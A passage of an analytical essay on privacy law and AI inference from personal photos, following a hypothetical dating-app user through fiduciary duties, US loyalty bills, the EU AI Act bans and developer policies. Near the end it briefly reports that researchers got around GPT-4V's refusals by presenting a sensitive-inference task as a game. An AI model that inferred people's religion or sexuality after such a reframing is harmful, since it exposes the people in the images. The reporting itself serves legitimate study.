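Directors already have duties to their company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, argue that Balkin's proposal would solve few of the problems of online platforms, and that to solve even those it would have to weaken directors' existing duties, distort fiduciary law, or both. Piety, in *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, agrees that the conflict between those duties and duties to users cannot be resolved, because these companies sell their users' attention.

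The objection that a duty of loyalty to users conflicts with directors' duties to shareholders isn't very convincing as a claim about what the law permits. Directors have to pursue profit within the law, so a statute requiring loyalty to users would restrict them much as safety rules restrict a carmaker. Investment firms also have shareholders, yet they owe duties to their clients. Andrew Tuch has defended the proposal against the charge that it conflicts with the corporate law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated.

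Serwin, Richards and colleagues, in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, go further and argue that Delaware law already requires a kind of data loyalty. Directors and officers of a business that depends on personal data must pay attention to where the data came from, whether using it is legal, and whether a change in the law could make the business unsustainable. But they owe this duty to the corporation, not to the people in the data. The duty might stop Mara's company from taking a reckless legal risk with her photos, but it would not help her if the company found a safe and profitable way to exploit them.

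The objection is much stronger as a point about incentives. If a company earns more the longer Mara stays single, a duty to match her well constantly conflicts with its interests, and a regulator would struggle to tell whether a bad match came from disloyalty or bad luck. Khan and Pozen also worry that calling such companies fiduciaries would make people complacent about their power and lead reformers to give up on stronger regulation. Hartzog and Richards concede that loyalty is not "a tool for all tasks".

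### Loyalty in the bills of 2025 and 2026

American legislators have recently tried to impose loyalty duties, mainly on chatbots. The most detailed attempt is Senate Bill 963, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), which went to a committee on 4 May 2026. It would forbid chatbot platforms to process data or design systems in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests, and it has separate duties on influence, personalisation, gatekeeping and collection. Platforms could collect only the minimum data they need for a legitimate purpose, and that purpose would have to match users' reasonable expectations. The bill therefore combines two of Solove's duties, loyalty and respect for reasonable expectations.

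None of this would apply to Mara's app, because it offers a button rather than a conversation. If the company added an assistant that chatted with her about her photos, the bill would probably cover it. The bill also departs from what Solove calls a "grand bargain", in which companies accept duties and people face fewer requests for consent, because users would have to click something like "I understand" at the start of every new interaction to confirm that they know they are dealing with a machine.

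The same duty of loyalty had appeared in Senate Bill 624 of 2025, as the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* shows. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, according to Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). In 2026 another North Carolina senator moved to add a loyalty duty for chatbots to a different bill.

Massachusetts considered a duty of loyalty that would have been more useful to Mara because it concerned sensitive data in general. In September 2025, while debating a privacy bill, the state senate rejected an amendment entitled "Requiring duty of loyalty for sensitive data", according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025). The senate then passed the bill with 40 votes in favour. The house passed its own version on 4 June 2026, and a week later the chambers appointed a committee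 to reconcile the versions, according to FastDemocracy's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts data privacy act* (2025).

### What the licence would cover for Mara

Under Solove's scheme, the company could not record that Mara probably has epilepsy and choose her matches accordingly. She would not reasonably expect a photo picker to do this, and it puts her at risk of losing matches over an illness that may be her flatmate's. But the licence could still allow the app to notice the medicine box, warn her that its label is readable in the background, and offer to crop the picture. This would serve her interests and fit the job she gave the app, and it would tell her nothing about her flatmate that she couldn't read on the box.

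The inference about Mara's separation is a more mixed case. She would expect a good photo picker to leave out pictures of her with a former boyfriend, which requires the app to guess that the man with his arm round her was a partner. The licence could cover that guess. She would not expect the company to store the month of the break-up, and using it to sell her a subscription would be disloyal.

Her emotional stability score is the hardest to justify. She would not expect one from an app that picks photos, and a score this inaccurate can do little to improve her matches. Solove's point that even a low risk can be unreasonable applies well here because the benefit is so small. Unlike laws that list sensitive subjects, these duties apply whether or not personality is listed.

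The company would make these judgements first, and regulators and courts would then review them case by case. Solove insists that they must not defer to the company about what is reasonable. He wants companies to be unsure whether their judgements will be upheld, because people whose data they hold are at risk too. This uncertainty works as a deterrent only if someone enforces the rules, and the OkCupid case is a poor precedent. It may also deter a small firm from offering something harmless, while a large one pays lawyers to work out what it can do. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing worked examples, as the EDPB does for consent.

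Reasonable expectations can also change. Elvy notes that large technology companies can shape how much privacy people expect. If every dating app starts producing personality insights, Mara's score will no longer be surprising. Solove bases reasonable expectations on idealised social norms rather than on whatever people happen to expect. This should slow the change, but regulators would have to decide which industry habits count as norms. The other duties would still protect Mara, since getting used to an unreliable score doesn't make it useful.

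### Whether the licence keeps a fiction alive

If the duties determine what the company may do, it's unclear what Mara's tap adds. Solove accepts that murky consent is a fiction and calls it "a necessary lie" that keeps the digital economy running. A critic can reply that the lie still does harm, because the company can keep telling everyone that its users agreed.

Solove tries to constrain the fiction of consent by asking what people would agree to if they could consent meaningfully. But people haven't permitted something just because they would have agreed to it. Mara and her neighbour might answer differently, and a rule based on what most people would accept doesn't give the company Mara's permission.

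The company may not scan the photos of people who don't tap to consent, and those who do can change their minds. These protections are worth having, and neither depends on Mara having foreseen a personality score.

The claim that consent comes in degrees is harder to defend. Mara's consent may be fully valid for choosing pictures and entirely absent for recording an illness, so calling it weak consent to everything misdescribes both. The evidence of consent, however, does come in degrees. A regulator who has only a consent screen and a tap to go on can be nearly certain that users meant to have their photos sorted and did not mean to be assessed for illness. Murky consent then becomes a rule for acting on doubtful evidence, which permits the uses that almost everyone must have had in mind and excludes those that hardly anyone did. On this reading, Solove could keep all four duties without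 the fiction that users consented.

### People who want the inference

Suppose Mara's neighbour also has epilepsy. She knows how such systems work, and she wants a dating app to infer her epilepsy from her photos and match her with people who won't panic if she has a seizure. A rule that protects Mara from this inference may stop her neighbour from choosing it.

Solove leaves the neighbour some room, because a company can go beyond people's reasonable expectations if it obtains actual rather than murky consent. Someone who understands the system and wants the result is the person most able to give actual consent. He also says that a risk isn't unreasonable merely because it is disadvantageous, since reasonable people buy lottery tickets. Yet he writes elsewhere that murky consent should be invalid if it is "a bad deal for people", and most lottery tickets are a bad deal. The lottery remark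 is the better guide, because otherwise regulators would be judging whether the neighbour's bargain was wise, which is the sort of control Solove wants to avoid. Richards and Hartzog face the same difficulty, because they define loyalty as promoting people's best interests, and the neighbour may disagree with a regulator about what hers are.

A better way to accommodate her is to let her start the process. If an app advertises itself as a way to find out what photos reveal about your health, its users should expect it to tell them. The *People-First Chatbot Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill with text dated 9 July 2026, uses a similar idea for chatbots. It would bar providers from using personal data beyond what the user had entered, unless they needed it to fulfil an express request. Someone who asks for an inference has had to think of it, so her request is much better evidence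 of consent than a tap to accept the company's proposal. This would serve the neighbour without exposing Mara, who never asked anyone to look for illnesses.

Companies could weaken the rule by writing the request themselves. A button marked "Ask what my photos say about my health" isn't very different from "Allow", particularly if it appears every time the user opens the app. The neighbour can ask only on her own behalf. If her photos also show medicine that belongs to a visiting friend, Solove's duty to avoid unreasonable risk would limit what the company could do with that information, however clearly she had asked.

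## Limits on inference that do not depend on consent

A person can consent to any inference about herself, but her consent doesn't settle what an app may infer about a friend whose medicine appears in her photos. Some rules limit inferences about everyone, including the person who consented, based on whether the evidence supports the inference and whether the inference suits the purpose it is used for. Murky consent comes close to this approach, but it still begins with the person agreeing.

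The legal article *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law* gives a general reason for limits that don't depend on consent. Privacy law regulates transactions in data, but the harm often comes from what is inferred from the data. A false inference can also be harmful. If a system wrongly infers that someone has HIV, anyone who wants to hurt them can use the result.

### A right to reasonable inferences

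The GDPR gives people some control over the data a company collects about them, but much less over what the company infers from it. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights to see, correct and delete them. They trace this to the Court of Justice, which has held that data protection law is not meant to guarantee accurate decisions. Someone who disputes an assessment has to rely on the law of the relevant field, such as lending or employment, and hardly any law covers how a dating app assesses its users.

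They propose a right to reasonable inferences. Before a company used a high-risk inference at scale, it would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The words "at scale" let companies experiment, since nobody can show that a method is reliable without trying it. Germany once had a similar rule for credit scoring. It required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and barred companies from predicting people's behaviour from their address alone.

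Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest that an inference should count as high-risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to. The second is that it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and the company uses it for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The epilepsy and separation inferences would meet the first condition because they are invasive. Mara's emotional stability score is hard to verify, but choosing her matches probably isn't a significant enough decision to meet the second, so the score would be high-risk only if it counted as damaging to her reputation.

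The company might well show that its model reads medicine labels accurately. It would struggle to show that a medicine box on a counter reveals which person is ill, or that illness is an acceptable reason to choose someone's matches. If the personality score did no better than the published networks, which put two people in the wrong order about two times in five, it would fail on reliability alone.

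The proposal also addresses a weakness in Solove's duties, which depend on what people reasonably expect. Wachter and Mittelstadt point out that a practice doesn't become justifiable by becoming normal. If every dating app scored faces, each company would still have to defend its scores. Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest judging whether an inference is acceptable by whether the damage to someone's privacy or reputation is in proportion to the expected benefit, and they don't want companies to make that judgment alone. People could still disagree about how much privacy a better match is worth.

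The person could contest an inference after the company has drawn it. Wachter and Mittelstadt give the example of a company that believes Jessie owns a home. Jessie can send documents showing otherwise, and the company then has good reason to correct its record. If a company predicts that Jade will default on a loan within five years, Jade cannot disprove the prediction but can argue that the company used irrelevant or incomplete data. The company would not have to change its mind in either case, because the right to contest is meant to open a dialogue while leaving companies free to evaluate people as they see fit.

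Contesting the inferences would be awkward for Mara. To remove "epilepsy", she might have to explain that the medicine is her flatmate's, which would reveal her flatmate's illness to the company. To challenge her personality score, she could offer to fill in the questionnaire, but that would give the company better information than it had before. The duty to justify inferences beforehand would protect her more, because she would not have to find out about the inference or disclose anything else.

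That duty could also help people whom the company cannot identify. Wachter and Mittelstadt want the law to govern inferences from any kind of data. They cite a shopping trolley that suggests products based on its contents and how fast the customer pushes it, which influences her without identifying her. A shop camera that infers people's temperament does much the same. Trade secrets are a further obstacle, since a company may claim that explaining an inference would reveal how its model works.

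### Conclusions that a portrait cannot support

In *Setting the Stage*, Engelmann and Grossklags (2019) propose a test of what counts as reasonable for pictures of people. They uploaded two portraits to the public demonstration of software from Clarifai, which received OkCupid users' photos. The software labelled the first "woman" and "portrait", but also "pretty", "charming" and "intelligence", although the picture came from a website of computer-generated faces and the woman did not exist. It labelled the second, a portrait of a real man, "man", "face", "smile" and "crazy".

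Engelmann and Grossklags ask whether more evidence of the same type could change an inference. In one of their examples, software labeled a photo of a man "smile". The label was wrong, because he did not seem to be smiling, but it was reasonable, because a photo can show whether someone is smiling. The software also inferred from the contents of a picture that a woman was indoors, which another photo of the same scene could have refuted. But no number of portraits could show whether she was intelligent or the man was crazy. Engelmann and Grossklags call these labels category mistakes, because the software treats a physical feature as evidence of a mental one. High accuracy wouldn't help, since the software would only be matching labels that people had assigned by making the same mistake.

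By this test, two of Mara's inferences are reasonable, though uncertain. A photo of her flatmate taking the tablets would count against the epilepsy inference, and new photos of her boyfriend would count against the separation. Engelmann and Grossklags would reject the emotional stability score because they hold that portraits cannot support any conclusion about a person's mental characteristics.

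That claim goes too far, because Kachur and colleagues trained their networks on people's own questionnaire answers, not on strangers' impressions of their faces, and the predictions were slightly better than chance. A face photo can therefore carry a little evidence about personality, perhaps through grooming or pose. The test works well for labels like "intelligence" if they come from people judging by looks, but less well for weak correlations with something measured independently. The better objection to Mara's score is that it is unreliable. The study is also an illustration with two pictures, so it cannot show how often such software makes category mistakes.

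Engelmann and Grossklags notice that their standard conflicts with privacy. Inferences tend to become more reasonable as a system collects more data about a person, so a company could improve its epilepsy inference by searching all 4,000 photos for more evidence. A rule that required only well-supported conclusions might therefore encourage more thorough scans, and it would still allow companies to infer things that are none of their business.

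### The norms of the setting

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why sharing the same information can be acceptable in one setting and not in another. It describes a flow of information by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. A flow respects privacy if it fits the norms of its setting. When a patient tells her neurologist about a seizure in confidence, the flow fits the norms of medicine. If the neurologist then tells the patient's employer, the flow breaches those norms because the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the information is the same.

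Consent is only one of the terms on which personal information can be shared. Doctors must report some infectious diseases whether or not the patient agrees, and most people accept this. Conversely, a patient's signed consent wouldn't make it appropriate for her employer to browse her medical file.

The theory explains something that theories of consent left open: why a doctor may look at a mole and suspect cancer, while Mara's app may not look at her kitchen and record epilepsy. People go to a doctor to have their health assessed, but they use a photo picker to find good photos. In dating, people usually decide for themselves when to tell someone about an illness. With the app, the company learns first and uses the information to choose Mara's matches, and she may never find out. The flatmate can also object, because Mara tapping "Allow" doesn't change the norms about who may learn of the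 flatmate's illness.

It is less clear that an inference is a flow of information, since nobody sent the company the word "epilepsy". The best answer is that the company now holds a different type of information from the one Mara gave it. She shared pictures of her kitchen, and different norms apply to medical records.

Norms can also be mistaken, and a new practice may not have any yet. Nissenbaum therefore accepts a new flow of information if it serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one. This test should stop dating companies from making personality scores acceptable merely by using them for years. But people disagree about what dating is for, and a regulator would find the theory harder to apply than a list of prohibited inferences.

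### Predictions made with other people's data

Mühlhoff's *Predictive privacy* (2023) addresses conclusions that a company can draw about someone only because other people disclosed information, a problem Barocas and Nissenbaum called the tyranny of the minority. He defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting personal information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment.

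Mühlhoff contrasts prediction with two older threats to privacy, intrusion (such as stealing a file) and re-identification. Re-identification became prominent after Massachusetts released the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependents in the late 1990s. The records had no names, but the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor's. Prediction requires neither intrusion nor re-identification, so the personality classifier can score Mara even if the volunteers whose questionnaires trained it are never identified.

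European law does little about this, because the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. Mühlhoff adds that, on current interpretations, a company can satisfy a request to delete data by anonymizing them, and could then keep training models on them.

Mühlhoff thinks accuracy doesn't excuse a prediction. Smoking and cancer may go together in a population, but predicting that Alice will develop cancer because she smokes is an uncertain claim about one person. He calls this step from population to individual the "prediction gap". In the earlier example of a platform that asked its users about a private trait, users who didn't answer would have the same complaint whether the model flagged them correctly or wrongly. Mühlhoff says his standard is stricter than a right to reasonable inferences, which he treats mainly as protection against inaccurate predictions. This is a little unfair to Wachter and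 Mittelstadt, since two of their three requirements concern whether an inference is acceptable at all.

His definition leaves some room for consent, because it covers only predictions that people don't know about or don't want. He therefore adds a broader one, in which predictive privacy protects the whole community against the predictive power of large data processors. The remedies that follow are collective:

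- Companies could use anonymised data and trained models only for limited purposes.
- Supervisors might have to register or approve predictive models before companies build them.
- Groups affected by discrimination could demand information about a model, and have it corrected or deleted.
- Consent might count only when its consequences affect nobody but the person who gives it.

Taken literally, the last proposal would end consent as a basis for analysing most photo libraries, because they include photos of other people. Mühlhoff instead wants public debate to produce a list of permitted uses, such as health research and spam filtering. That would help Mara's flatmate, who could not protect herself by refusing consent. But the protection would depend on what the list permits, and legislators have a poor record of anticipating which inferences matter.

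Mara's personality score is the clearest case of the wrong he describes, since the epilepsy label doesn't depend on other people's disclosures.

### What the EU AI Act bans

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, bans the sale and use of two kinds of inference system, even if the person consents. The first is systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The second is systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains in detail how the European Commission interprets these bans, but only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

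Unlike the GDPR, the EU AI Act counts measurements of a body as biometric data even if they can't identify anyone. Its ban therefore covers a network that turns a face into a single score, provided the score concerns one of the listed traits. The European Commission gives the example of a social media platform that analyses the faces in users' photos to guess their politics and send them political messages. The ban also applies if the platform guesses their sexual orientation to choose advertisements.

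The Commission's other examples show how much depends on the method, the place and the person concerned.

| Banned | Not banned | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring religion from a face or tattoos | Inferring religion from a cross or scarf | Clothes and accessories are not biometric data |
| Inferring a call-centre worker's anger from their voice | Inferring a customer's anger from their voice | The ban covers workers, not customers |
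| Inferring that an employee is unhappy | Noting that a news presenter is smiling | A smile is a visible expression, not an inferred emotion |
| Measuring students' interest or anxiety | Tracking their eyes in an online exam | Eye tracking alone infers no emotion |
| A school requiring a language app that reads emotions | A person choosing the same app at home | The ban covers educational institutions |

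The exception for medical and safety reasons is narrow. It allows emotion recognition that helps an employee with autism or makes a workplace more accessible to blind people. It doesn't allow an employer to look for burnout or depression, or to monitor stress in general. Marie, the surgeon in Prégent's example, had agreed to the hospital's emotion monitor as part of her job. Under the Act, her agreement would not help the hospital, which would have to show that the monitor protected patients' lives or health, that it was strictly necessary, and that no less intrusive method would work.

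Neither ban contains an exception for consent. The omission looks deliberate, because a newer ban in the Act has one. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A company that breaks this ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms the start date.

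The newer ban came with amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026. The amendments delay some of the Act's other requirements, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, but the two bans on inference remain in force. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

Neither ban covers any of the three inferences about Mara. Illness and relationship status aren't on the list, and under the guidelines, identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition. The emotional stability score does come from her face, but it describes personality, which isn't on the list either, and a dating app is neither a workplace nor a school. If the app read her mood from her selfies instead, it would be high-risk under the Act. The company would have extra obligations but could still do it.

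Another ban in the Act may come closer to covering Mara's app. It prohibits scoring people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. If the app showed Mara to fewer people because of a personality score or a medicine box in her kitchen, she could argue that the ban applies. The company would reply that it had only made different recommendations, and it is hard to predict who would win.

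A practice that the AI Act allows can still be illegal under other laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes. The epilepsy record, for example, would need explicit consent under the GDPR, though the personality score probably wouldn't.

### What developers forbid

AI developers also set limits on inference. OpenAI trained GPT-4V, released in 2023, to refuse what it called ungrounded inferences, meaning conclusions about a person that neither the image nor the user's text supports. This limit resembles Engelmann and Grossklags's test. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from classifying people by personal traits or biometric data to infer sensitive attributes, and from inferring emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. The rule on emotions closely follows the AI Act.

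The evidence on whether such limits work is discouraging. Tömekçe and colleagues got around GPT-4V's refusals by presenting the task as a game, and the Llama models in the Priva-See study inferred some participants' religion and sexual orientation. Newer models may refuse more often than the older ones tested, but a refusal still depends on the model recognising that a request calls for sensitive information. A dating company's request to summarise someone's lifestyle doesn't mention any sensitive trait, and a medicine label in the image would be a good reason to mention epilepsy in the summary.

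A company can also avoid a developer's rules by training its own personality classifier, as Mara's app may have done. Developers can also change their rules whenever they like. Meta, for example, removed its ban on inferring religion or politics from biometric data, at least from its global terms. A user who had relied on that ban would have had no say in its removal.

### Whether bans are paternalistic

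Paternalism means restricting people's choices for their own good. A ban on inference that applies even when people consent seems paternalistic, because it gives no weight to an adult's considered agreement. This objection is most serious when the person would benefit from the inference.

Suppose a man photographs a mole on his arm and asks an app whether it could be skin cancer. The answer may save his life. The AI Act's two bans don't cover the app, since health isn't among the listed traits, and the Commission expressly allows systems to sort patients' images by skin colour for cancer diagnosis. A right to reasonable inferences would help him, because the company would have to show that its app can detect cancer. Under contextual integrity, the inference is also acceptable as long as the result goes to him and not to his insurer.

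Mühlhoff's limit on consent is harder to defend in this case. The app learned from other patients' photos, and a finding of cancer may reveal something about the man's relatives, so the consequences don't affect only him. The app would therefore need a legal basis other than his consent, such as a place on the list of permitted uses. That might work for cancer, but people with rarer needs could wait a long time before the public debates their needs.

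When a blind user asks an app to describe faces, the inference concerns someone else, which raises a different problem. Users of Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, asked for descriptions of the people they met and saw in photos when OpenAI tested GPT-4V with the app. Sighted people get this information by looking. The AI Act allows most of these descriptions. An app may say that someone is smiling, has grey hair or is wearing a headscarf, but it may not infer from the shape of their face that they are Muslim.

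Sighted people often make guesses like that. Under the ban, a blind user can still hear a description of what a sighted person would see and make her own guesses. A machine's guess about religion from a face would add little except false confidence. The ban is also not paternalistic in this case, because it protects the woman being described, who has not consented.

The ban on emotion recognition at work also protects workers other than the one who consents. If an employer could monitor consenting workers, those who are calm and confident would have little reason to refuse, so the employer might suspect that anyone who did refuse had something to hide. Each worker who consented would make refusing riskier for the others. A worker can reasonably support a rule that prevents the employer from asking, just as she might support a limit on working hours that she would sometimes like to exceed.

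The objection is stronger when the worker wants the result for herself. An employee who fears burnout might want software that monitors her face through her webcam and warns her to rest. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system intended to detect burnout at work remains banned, with no exception for a worker who asks for it. Yet the guidelines allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for personal training if the results don't reach the people responsible for staff and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. The same condition would suit the employee's software. If she alone saw the warnings, her employer could not use them against her, and her request would be good evidence that she wanted them.

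This suggests that consent should create an exception only when the person asks for the inference, the result goes to her alone and the company can show that the method works. The photo also has to be of her, which is difficult to check. An app that offered to infer people's sexual orientation from their own selfies would probably also work on a classmate's photo. A skin-cancer app has the same weakness, but people have less reason to misuse it on a stranger's mole, and the benefit to honest users is far greater.

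The benefit also depends on whether people already know the answer. The man with the mole doesn't know whether he has cancer, so he can learn something from the inference. Most people know their own religion, politics, union membership and sexual orientation, traits that the AI Act protects. If they want an app to use one of these, they can type it in, so they lose almost nothing if inferring it from their faces is banned. Someone unsure of their sexual orientation might want a machine's opinion, but a classifier that relies partly on grooming and lighting would be a poor guide. Engelmann and Grossklags also worry that people may start to conform to what a system infers about them.

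Mara's neighbour, who wants a dating app to take her epilepsy into account, is in the same position. If the app gave her a box to tick, it would not need to detect medicine in photos of her kitchen.
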